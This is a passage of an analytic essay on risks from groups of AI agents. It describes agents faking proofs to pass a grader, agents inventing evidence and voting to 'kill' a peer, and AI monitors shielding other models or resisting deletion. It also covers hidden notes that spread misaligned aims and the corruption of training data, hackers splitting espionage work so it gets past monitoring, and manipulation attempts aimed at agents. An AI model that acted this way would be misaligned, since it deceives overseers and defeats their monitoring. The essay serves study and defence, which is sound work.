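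The principle that users should help make the rules is harder to transfer to agents. Ostrom's communities benefited from it because users know local conditions and are more willing to follow rules they helped write. The first advantage carries over, since DeepMind's agents found the flaw and proposed better checks. There is little evidence that agents are also more willing to follow rules they helped write. Researchers could test this by imposing a rule on one swarm, having another adopt the same rule by vote, and comparing how often each breaks it.

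The fishermen also depended on the fish, whereas DeepMind's agents had no lasting stake in the mathematics. Agents could vote to allow the cheat. If nobody changed sides, the agents that knew about it would have voted 24 to 14 against it, but a ban that required a majority of all 100 agents would have needed 27 more votes from the 62 that hadn't noticed the cheat. Agents that agree among themselves may also ignore their owners, as in the contest that Anthropic's agents held to decide which programming language would win. Owners could sensibly set the purpose of the work and the maximum penalty, while agents propose how to check proofs and settle disputes.

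### Better incentives instead of better judges

Anthropic makes a more general case for institutions. Besides courts, it points to markets, which combine information scattered among many people; reputation, which penalises manipulation; and peer review, which lets a dissenting reviewer be heard. In Anthropic's view, these institutions change the incentives around communication so that too much or too little trust gets corrected, without making any individual a better judge of truth.

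An institution of this kind could help with the hiring problem, in which four agents each held one decisive fact but kept discussing the facts they all knew. It could require each agent, before voting, to state one thing that nobody else had mentioned. The group would then hear all four merits of the better candidate, without any agent needing better judgment.

But this is a change of procedure, and it may have little to do with incentives. Peer review also catches some errors that authors had nothing to gain from, because a second person reads the work. That matters for agents, since many of their failures are mistakes. Anthropic also understates how much people learn from institutions. A trader who loses money, or a scientist whose reviewers find an error, usually judges better next time. Agents without lasting memory don't learn this way, so institutions may do less for them than for people.

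Markets and peer review also depend on people seeing things differently. Ten reviewers running on the same model may all miss the same error, however good their incentives are. Anthropic used peer review in a search for security flaws, in which 45 agents reviewed one another's findings and a separate agent made the final decision. Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws this way. But Anthropic didn't compare this with a swarm without peer review, so we can't tell how much the reviews contributed.

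### What a reputation requires

Anthropic observes that agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose". Giving them a reputation is difficult, because a bad one deters cheating only if the cheat can't easily take on a new identity.

Suppose a seller's agent can gain $40 by inventing a rival bid for a bicycle, and buyers pay $5 more per sale to agents with a good record. If the agent expects 100 more sales, its good name is worth $500, and lying is foolish. But if it can open a new account and win the same trust after four sales, discovery costs it only $20, and lying pays. In general, an agent that gains g from a lie, and would lose b on each of the n sales it takes to rebuild trust, has a reason to lie whenever

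g > nb

To deter the lie, buyers would have to withhold the extra $5 from newcomers for more than eight sales. Honest newcomers would also go without that money, so letting sellers easily take new names makes trade worse even when nobody lies.

If an owner makes ten copies of a trusted agent, all ten can present the same record. If one copy commits fraud, that is good evidence about the other nine, because they share a model and perhaps instructions, though it isn't obvious that the fraud should count against them. An owner can also change an agent's instructions or underlying model without changing its name, and the agent's record of honest dealing then describes only the earlier version.

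A useful reputation would therefore need to link past dealings to the version of the agent that carried them out, test results to the model, and responsibility for damage to the owner. The owner stays the same when the agent gets a new name, so if bad marks follow the owner, opening 88 accounts won't remove them.

The companion report to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists traceable identity and auditability among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Audit records would have to be kept where the agents can't edit them. Some agents in Anthropic's conflict experiment disguised their code as a rival's, so anyone who punished the apparent author could easily punish the wrong agent.

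Owners matter because they can pay compensation. Mint's opinion column *Agentic AI can run amok* calls for records of who deployed which agents so that courts can assign liability. Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* objects that liability law is designed for one actor, one action and one harm, and doesn't work when thousands of interactions cause the damage. Records would help to divide the blame in such cases but wouldn't settle how much each owner should bear.

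Some agents may have no owner. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* predicts agents that move between computers and pay for their own computing. Even a perfect record of such an agent's conduct would not identify anyone to sue. The remaining sanction would be exclusion. Other agents could refuse to trade with it, and computing companies could refuse to host it.

### When the police are wrong

DeepMind's agents lacked the power to punish, but giving agents that power also has dangers. The most basic is false accusation, which makes automatic punishment more harmful when cheating is rarer. A reviewing agent might flag 80 per cent of cheats and 5 per cent of honest agents. In a swarm of 100 with 14 cheats, it would flag about 11 cheats and four honest agents. In a population of 1,000 with ten cheats, it would flag eight cheats and about 50 honest agents, so roughly six in seven of the accused would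 be innocent.

Requiring several accusers protects innocent agents only if the accusers judge independently. On Microsoft's platform, agents invented evidence to support a false accusation. Barkley reports that another group went as far as punishment, voting to "kill" a peer.

When DeepMind's agents objected to a suspect proof, any agent could open it, find the altered symbol and confirm the fraud, whereas nobody on Microsoft's platform could check a vague claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously. Agents can probably police one another much more safely where an accuser has to supply evidence that others can reproduce. Elsewhere, an accusation could lead to a reversible step, such as delaying a payment, until a person has looked at the case.

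The power to punish would also attract manipulators. If five complaints were enough to suspend a seller, one person with 88 accounts could do this to any competitor. Counting complaints by owner rather than by account would make this harder, though a manipulator could still persuade honest agents to complain. Agents might also punish each other without being manipulated. In Anthropic's experiment, agents locked each other out simply because their instructions conflicted.

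Agents that police others too leniently would also be a problem. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports research in which AI monitors shielded other AI systems, though critics think the design of the test may explain the result. Anderson warns that misbehaviour may be correlated across copies of a model, so a watcher running on the same model could share the fault it is supposed to catch. DeepMind's agents had identical weights, yet some cheated and others objected, so the correlation isn't complete. A watcher running on a different model would still be safer.

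People can't easily take over the monitoring themselves. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigators noticed no lies in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis of the Hugging Face transcripts but weren't confident they would have detected one. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but thinks that will probably change.

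### Safety in the shared environment

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, compare agents to a fleet of 100 fishing boats that hears a warning about whales. Ninety turn back and ten carry on. The ten return with a catch, so next time fewer captains will turn back. Bariach and Law argue that agents work without a central authority, fines or reputations, and that under these conditions well-aligned agents will lose out to less scrupulous ones. They still consider training safe agents essential, but want equally serious investment in the conditions and incentives under which agents meet, because no open environment will contain only well-behaved agents.

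Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* that researchers should study groups of agents as governed systems when the agents share limited resources. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) proposes building governance into groups of agents.

DeepMind's swarm fits the story of the boats quite well. The problems ran out even though 86 agents didn't cheat. The five that gave in did so partly because honesty was no longer rewarded, as Bariach and Law would predict. But the 24 objectors faced the same incentives and didn't give in. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat that most agents on some other models copied, so the model matters as well as the environment.

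The two approaches also support each other. Fourteen cheating agents produced 34 fakes in 27 minutes, or at most about 11 minutes of one agent's time per fake. At that pace, a single cheating agent would have needed about six hours to use up the problems, so better-behaved agents would have given a person most of a working day to read the complaints and repair the grader.

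## From harm among agents to harm to people

The fake proofs in DeepMind's swarm spoiled a contest between agents but hurt nobody outside it. Similar behaviour can hurt people in three ways. A manipulated agent can lose its owner's money or leak their secrets. A group of agents can make the public believe that an opinion is widely shared when it isn't. And many agents inside one organisation can turn harmful at about the same time.

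### Losses to owners

Owners lose something through other agents if three things are true:

1. Other agents try to get money, data or access from the owner's agent.
2. Some of these attempts succeed.
3. Nothing stops the loss from reaching the owner.

*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) examined 228,684 posts from more than 39,500 Moltbook accounts over seventeen days. The researchers, with help from a language model, classified 18.28 per cent of the posts, about 41,800, as toxic, manipulative or malicious. They found 74 kinds of malicious behaviour, including attempts to collect passwords or get agents to install untrusted add-ons, and instructions to run commands on the agent's computer. Much of this appeared in ordinary discussions of how agents work, where an agent looking for technical help would read it.

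Simula's figure of about 2 per cent is much lower, probably because Simula counted only hidden instructions. The 10a Labs total also includes posts that were merely abusive, so it overstates the number of attempted thefts.

The evidence that such attempts succeed comes from attacks that researchers staged, such as AE Studio's forum and the relay message on Microsoft's platform. Nobody has counted the owners who lost something through Moltbook. A lack of reported losses would be weak evidence that losses are rare, because few of the agents that gave AE Studio's forum their token told their users unprompted. Owners who rely on their agents to report leaks may never hear of most leaks.

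The size of a loss depends on what the owner lets the agent do. If an agent faces n manipulation attempts a year, each succeeds with probability p, and the agent can lose at most L each time, the expected yearly loss is at most npL. With 500 attempts, a one in 1,000 chance of success and a spending limit of $100 each time, that maximum is $50. Raising the spending limit to $5,000 makes it $2,500. For purchases, this can be treated as ordinary fraud, which banks and shops already manage with limits, refunds and requests for confirmation. This approach works poorly for medical records or private messages, because a refund can't make them secret again.

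Developers can also train agents to resist exploitation, but this may shift the harm to customers and competitors if the agents treat everyone as an opponent. Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation reports that Anthropic traced the cartels, lies and unpaid refunds in Vending-Bench Arena to training in business and in resisting hostile agents. He says the behaviour disappeared once Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, although Andon Labs still saw that model fix prices.

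### Agents that imitate public agreement

To mislead the public about what other people think, agents have to coordinate, look like independent people, and change the minds of a real audience. Simulations show that agents can coordinate, but there is little evidence so far that they change real audiences' minds.

The best-known simulation comes from the University of Southern California and its partners. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi et al., 2025) describes a small imitation of the social network X with 50 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were operators, told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles drawn from real Twitter users in the 2020 American election. Half of these 40 agents were sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed it.

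In one version, the operators knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their fellow operators were. In the most organised version, they reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed strategies, which a separate agent combined into a shared plan. Each version ran three times, for 50 rounds.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Shared plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
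| Original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Ordinary users' re-shares per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Ordinary users' comments per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Orlando and colleagues stress that knowing one's teammates worked nearly as well as planning together, but most of the coordination occurred without either. Nine of the 49 agents that an operator could re-share were fellow operators, so if operators had chosen at random, about 18 per cent of their re-shares would have gone to each other. Operators that knew only the goal reached 82 per cent, presumably because an agent looking for posts with the hashtag would mostly find other operators' posts.

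The names alone probably did not produce the rest, either. The main text says that the operators received no explicit guidelines for coordination, but the appendix describes the prompt that named the teammates as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". The agents may therefore have worked together partly because they were told to.

The ordinary users re-shared operators' posts more often when the operators were better organised, but the operators didn't reach a more varied audience. Orlando and colleagues point out that using a hashtag doesn't mean agreeing with the campaign. The ordinary users also ran on the same model as the operators, so the experiment can't show that such a campaign would persuade people.

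*USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), the university's own account, reports that the researchers later found consistent results with 500 agents. It quotes one of them, Luca Luceri, as saying that such campaigns are "already technically possible". The simulation supports the coordination part of this claim.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a warning published in *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) explain why AI swarms might persuade real people. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared aims in varied styles, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older networks of fake accounts can often be detected because they post the same thing at the same time, but a swarm could give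 each account its own slang and habits.

People adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think, so one person controlling a thousand accounts could influence them as much as a thousand separate people would. Schroeder and colleagues add that a swarm of such accounts could harass critics until they withdrew from public life. Exposing the swarm might still benefit the people behind it, because readers who learn that many accounts are fake may stop trusting the real ones.

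Schroeder and colleagues' own historical example is a reason for caution. In 2016, 1 per cent of Twitter users saw 70 per cent of the content from a Russian influence operation, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They point to the cost and slowness of human work, which AI could remove. But if the operation had little effect because few undecided people saw it, cheaper and faster posts won't necessarily make such operations more effective. The paper makes its predictions conditional on how platforms rank posts and make money.

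### Influence campaigns in real elections

Networks of accounts that use AI already exist. Fast Company's *How GenAI makes foreign influence campaigns on social media even worse* describes 1,140 accounts that used ChatGPT to promote fake news sites and cryptocurrency scams. The accounts replied to each other as well as to people. DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024) describes a network in which some accounts announced that they were AI models. Elise Thomas, the researcher who found it, saw little sign that it was influencing anyone.

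The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a bigger test. Before the vote, the monitoring company Cyabra estimated that about one in nine posts about six campaigns showed signs of inauthentic activity, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections*. It also said that real users accounted for 99.8 per cent of views on X. If that means views of real users' posts, and if one in nine posts on X was fake, the average fake post got about one-sixtieth as many views as the average real one. Real people ran some of the fake profiles, so these figures don't measure the activity of AI agents alone.

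CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that three China-linked groups of accounts drew most of their attention from within their own circles. In the USC simulation, the operators also mostly re-shared each other's posts, which counted as successful coordination. In a real election, the same pattern can mean that the posts are not reaching voters.

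One fabricated video did reach a large audience. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes a Russian operation that posted two videos from a new account with few followers. Fifteen suspected bots immediately shared them, and about 12 hours later three accounts with large followings shared one of the videos. One of the two drew about 857,000 views within 24 hours. The bots may have helped at the start, but the large accounts probably gave the campaign its audience.

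None of this proves that such campaigns are harmless. Experts told CNA that some operations may still be undiscovered, and that an election result can't show a gradual loss of trust. But the evidence doesn't show anything close to the scenario in *Science*. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, reports "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. Schroeder and colleagues expect mixed teams first, in which people supply local knowledge and credibility and AI supplies volume and translation.

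That paper also describes how a false majority online could mislead people who never see it. Only 36 per cent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, but they include many journalists, politicians and civil servants. If these people mistake the false majority for national opinion, they may report it as such on the radio, where listeners can't inspect the accounts behind it.

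### Text planted for later models

A swarm of agents might also get its claims into the training data of later models by flooding the web with invented discussions, a tactic called LLM grooming. People would then hear the claims from a chatbot they trust. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues believe the pro-Kremlin Pravda network already uses this tactic, because it duplicates articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit.

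Such a network may not succeed in influencing chatbots. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested four chatbots in April 2025 with 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims. Only 5 per cent of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site, usually while calling the claim unverified or disputed. Almost all of these citations came in response to narrow questions that reliable sources had written little about. The paper therefore attributes them to gaps in reliable information rather than to grooming.

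The two explanations could both be true, since anyone who wants to plant a claim has good reason to choose a subject that nobody else covers. The chatbots could also search the web, so their answers don't show what they learned in training.

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked at training more directly through six studies, including a search for state-coordinated media in open training data, training experiments and audits of commercial models. They found that models are more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This comparison between countries is only a correlation, but it fits their wider conclusion that government control of the media already affects models through their training data. However, governments shaped that text, and nobody has shown a swarm producing enough text to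 affect models.

### Values that spread inside an organisation

A company might run thousands of copies of one model on its code, its customers' accounts and the development of its next model. In 2025, Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* set out how such copies could turn harmful after passing their safety tests:

1. A model behaves well in nearly all sessions, but in a few it forms a long-term aim that its developer would reject.
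2. An agent with such an aim has a reason to make later agents share it, because they can help to achieve it.
3. Agents share a lasting memory, so one agent's note can reach many others.
4. The aim becomes common, and the agents start to act on it even in situations where the original model would have behaved well.

Redwood's example is a model that sometimes objects to how its company treats AI systems. Occasionally, a copy of the model leaves a note that people can't read, urging later copies to care more about AI welfare. The concern grows until the copies secretly corrupt the training data of future models to gain power over the company.

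Tests before release could easily miss this. If one session in 100,000 produces such a note, testers who run 10,000 sessions have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing none. A service with a million sessions a day would average ten a day. Testers could fill a memory with artificial notes, but Redwood doubts that they could reproduce a long history in which agents keep some notes and discard others.

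Redwood called the risk speculative because there were no clear examples and it wasn't obvious how values would pass from one agent to another. It is now largely clear how they could. The experiments on mind viruses and inherited goals, and the Hugging Face attack, showed that ordinary notes, persona files and message boards can all carry goals or habits between agents. But researchers supplied the goals in those experiments, and OpenAI's agents used their boards to pass a test. Nobody has yet documented a long-term aim that arose unprompted and then spread through a working organisation.

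An agent with a reason to spread an aim won't necessarily succeed either, since other agents may refuse it, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with the bred ideas. The company also starts with an advantage, because the original model was mostly well behaved. Redwood Research suggests resetting the memory from time to time, dividing it into separate stores, and having a copy of the model without access to the memory watch the other copies. Each of these measures has a drawback. For example, a watcher without the memory may lack the information it needs to recognise a bad action.

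### When copies fail together

AI agents can be dangerous even if their harmful aims are short-lived. Much of the worry about AI takeover concerns a model that secretly pursues the same goal in every situation. Anderson argues that a large group of agents could also turn harmful suddenly because its members react the same way to the same circumstances. Agents might pass the harmful behaviour to each other, or all pick it up from something they share, such as a company's code or a popular website.

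If he is right, showing that a model has no constant hidden goal isn't enough to show that thousands of copies are safe. Monitoring also becomes less reliable. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1 per cent of sessions and a monitor misses one case in ten. If their failures are independent, misbehaviour goes undetected in 0.1 per cent of sessions. If the text that corrupts the agent always stops the monitor from detecting the misbehaviour too, the figure is 1 per cent. Anderson therefore recommends monitors from a different model family than the agent's. Axios reported in April 2026 that models may protect other models from deletion even when this conflicts with their task.

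Copies of a model don't always fail together. In DeepMind's swarm, some cheated while others objected. Anderson considers Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of present risks broadly reasonable, but expects many of its arguments to fail as models become more capable and train more with other agents.

### Do swarms become more ambitious?

Anderson also claims that swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. He says the argument loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen on indirect takeover risk from agent swarms. He describes three processes, which he calls formation, drift and selection.

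Formation depends on which agents look for help. Imagine 1,000 agents, 990 with modest goals and ten with ambitious ones, and suppose nine of the ambitious agents get stuck and look for help. If 30 per cent of the modest agents also get stuck, 297 of them will look for help, and ambitious agents will make up only about 3 per cent of those looking. If better models get stuck on 1 per cent of modest goals, about ten modest agents will look for help, and ambitious agents will make up nearly half of those looking.

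The agents that attacked Hugging Face did look for other agents after getting stuck. But many of their tasks were impossible, so even agents with the modest goal of passing a test needed help. The calculation also assumes that some agents start with ambitious goals, which current models generally don't have.

Drift would happen inside a swarm. An agent that acquires an ambitious goal has more reason to recruit others, so Anderson expects such goals to spread. Whether they do depends on how the others respond. If agents with an ambitious goal try to recruit twice as often but succeed a third as often per attempt, the goal will spread only two-thirds as fast as a modest one. Anderson acknowledges that it is unclear whether ambitious goals spread more readily per attempt. He also gives the main evidence against drift, which is that the Hugging Face swarm kept to its narrow goal of getting answers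 for its test.

Shutting swarms down would tend to select for those that are harder to find and more persistent. Anderson gives the example of agents that set up new message boards after OpenAI had wiped the old one. He infers that surviving swarms will also be more ambitious, but a swarm can persistently pursue a narrow goal, such as finding a test's answers. A tendency of the model, rather than one swarm's goal, probably survived the wipe. Anderson also suggests that later models may learn to form swarms from accounts of this one in their training data, though he doesn't expect a single incident to have a large effect.

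Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, calls the explanation of OpenAI's swarms "relatively mundane". That is a fair answer to talk of civilisations, but a mundane explanation doesn't make the swarms safe, since the mundane goal of passing a test led them to attack another company.

### Testing for spread after release

According to Anderson, the safety reports that companies publish with new models contain hardly any tests of groups of agents. He found only Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests of Claude Opus 5's ability to work with other agents.

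A test of deployment-time spread (spread after a model is in use) would place a well-behaved model in a setting where another agent had already misbehaved. The model might inherit half-finished sabotage, a misleading summary, a memory file, a comment in shared code or a colleague's message. Testers would record whether the model continued, ignored or corrected the harmful work, and whether it told anyone.

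They would also need to give the same task to agents with clean notes. The effect of the bad notes is the rate of harmful actions among agents that read them minus the rate among agents that read clean ones. For example, if 12 per cent of agents cause harm after reading the bad notes and 2 per cent do so after reading clean ones, the bad notes raise the rate by 10 percentage points. Repeating the test with different kinds of text would show which kinds a company most needs to watch.

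Another measure is how long the change lasts as one agent hands over to the next. If a harmful aim survives each handover with probability q, it survives k handovers with probability qᵏ. With q = 0.8, it has an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten handovers. With q = 0.98, the chance is 82 per cent, so a difference that looks small in a one-step test can become large over a long project. Testers should also check whether agents write the aim into new places, and whether copies that read the same note fail together.

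In such tests, testers usually have to invent the earlier agent's work, and a model may notice that this history is artificial. It might then behave better than usual because it suspects a test, or continue the harmful work because it thinks it is playing a role. Using notes from real deployments would help. Repeating safety tests while a model is in use, as Redwood Research suggests, would also help, though the testers may already be working on the next model.

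### Who answers when no single agent is at fault

Each step of a harmful plan may look harmless by itself. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage. Anderson explains that the group got the work past Anthropic's monitoring by having Claude divide it into tasks that looked harmless and give them to other Claude agents. It is much easier to blame the hackers, who planned the whole operation, than an agent that saw only one of these tasks.

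Responsibility is harder to assign for harm that nobody planned. It has to fall on people or companies, because a swarm of agents has no money to compensate its victims. Treating the swarm itself as an agent, as Anderson suggests when explaining the Hugging Face attack, may still help researchers predict what it will do. In that case, OpenAI chose the models, ran the test, switched off some safeguards and let the test continue after an alert, so responsibility need not be divided among 700 agents.

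When the agents have different owners, it is sensible to test each owner's responsibility by whether the harm would have happened without their agent, but this test can clear everyone. Suppose ten shops' agents each send 100 requests a second to a delivery company's booking system, which fails above 600. The system would still have failed without the first shop's agent, because the other nine would have sent 900. The same is true of every shop, so no single shop made the difference, although together they caused the failure.

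It would be fairer to ask what each party controlled and could have foreseen. The shops set their agents' instructions and limits. The delivery company could have capped the number of requests from each customer. If all ten agents ran on one model that tends to flood busy systems, its developer may be more responsible than any of the shops. Anthropic, for instance, has already seen its agents do this in an experiment, while a shopkeeper with one agent would have had little reason to expect it.

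Dividing liability between the developer and owners makes sense, even if courts can't measure each share exactly. Owners would have less reason to supervise their agents if the developer paid for everything, and the developer would have less reason to fix a fault that affects all its customers if owners did.

When a swarm of AI agents fakes public agreement, most of the blame belongs to whoever gave it that goal, but that person may live abroad or be impossible to identify. The platform is easier to find, and it may profit from the fake activity. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues propose denying revenue to content that malicious swarms spread and requiring platforms to publish audited figures on automated traffic. They also warn that governments could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively, and that politicians who benefit from manipulation may not want to restrict it.
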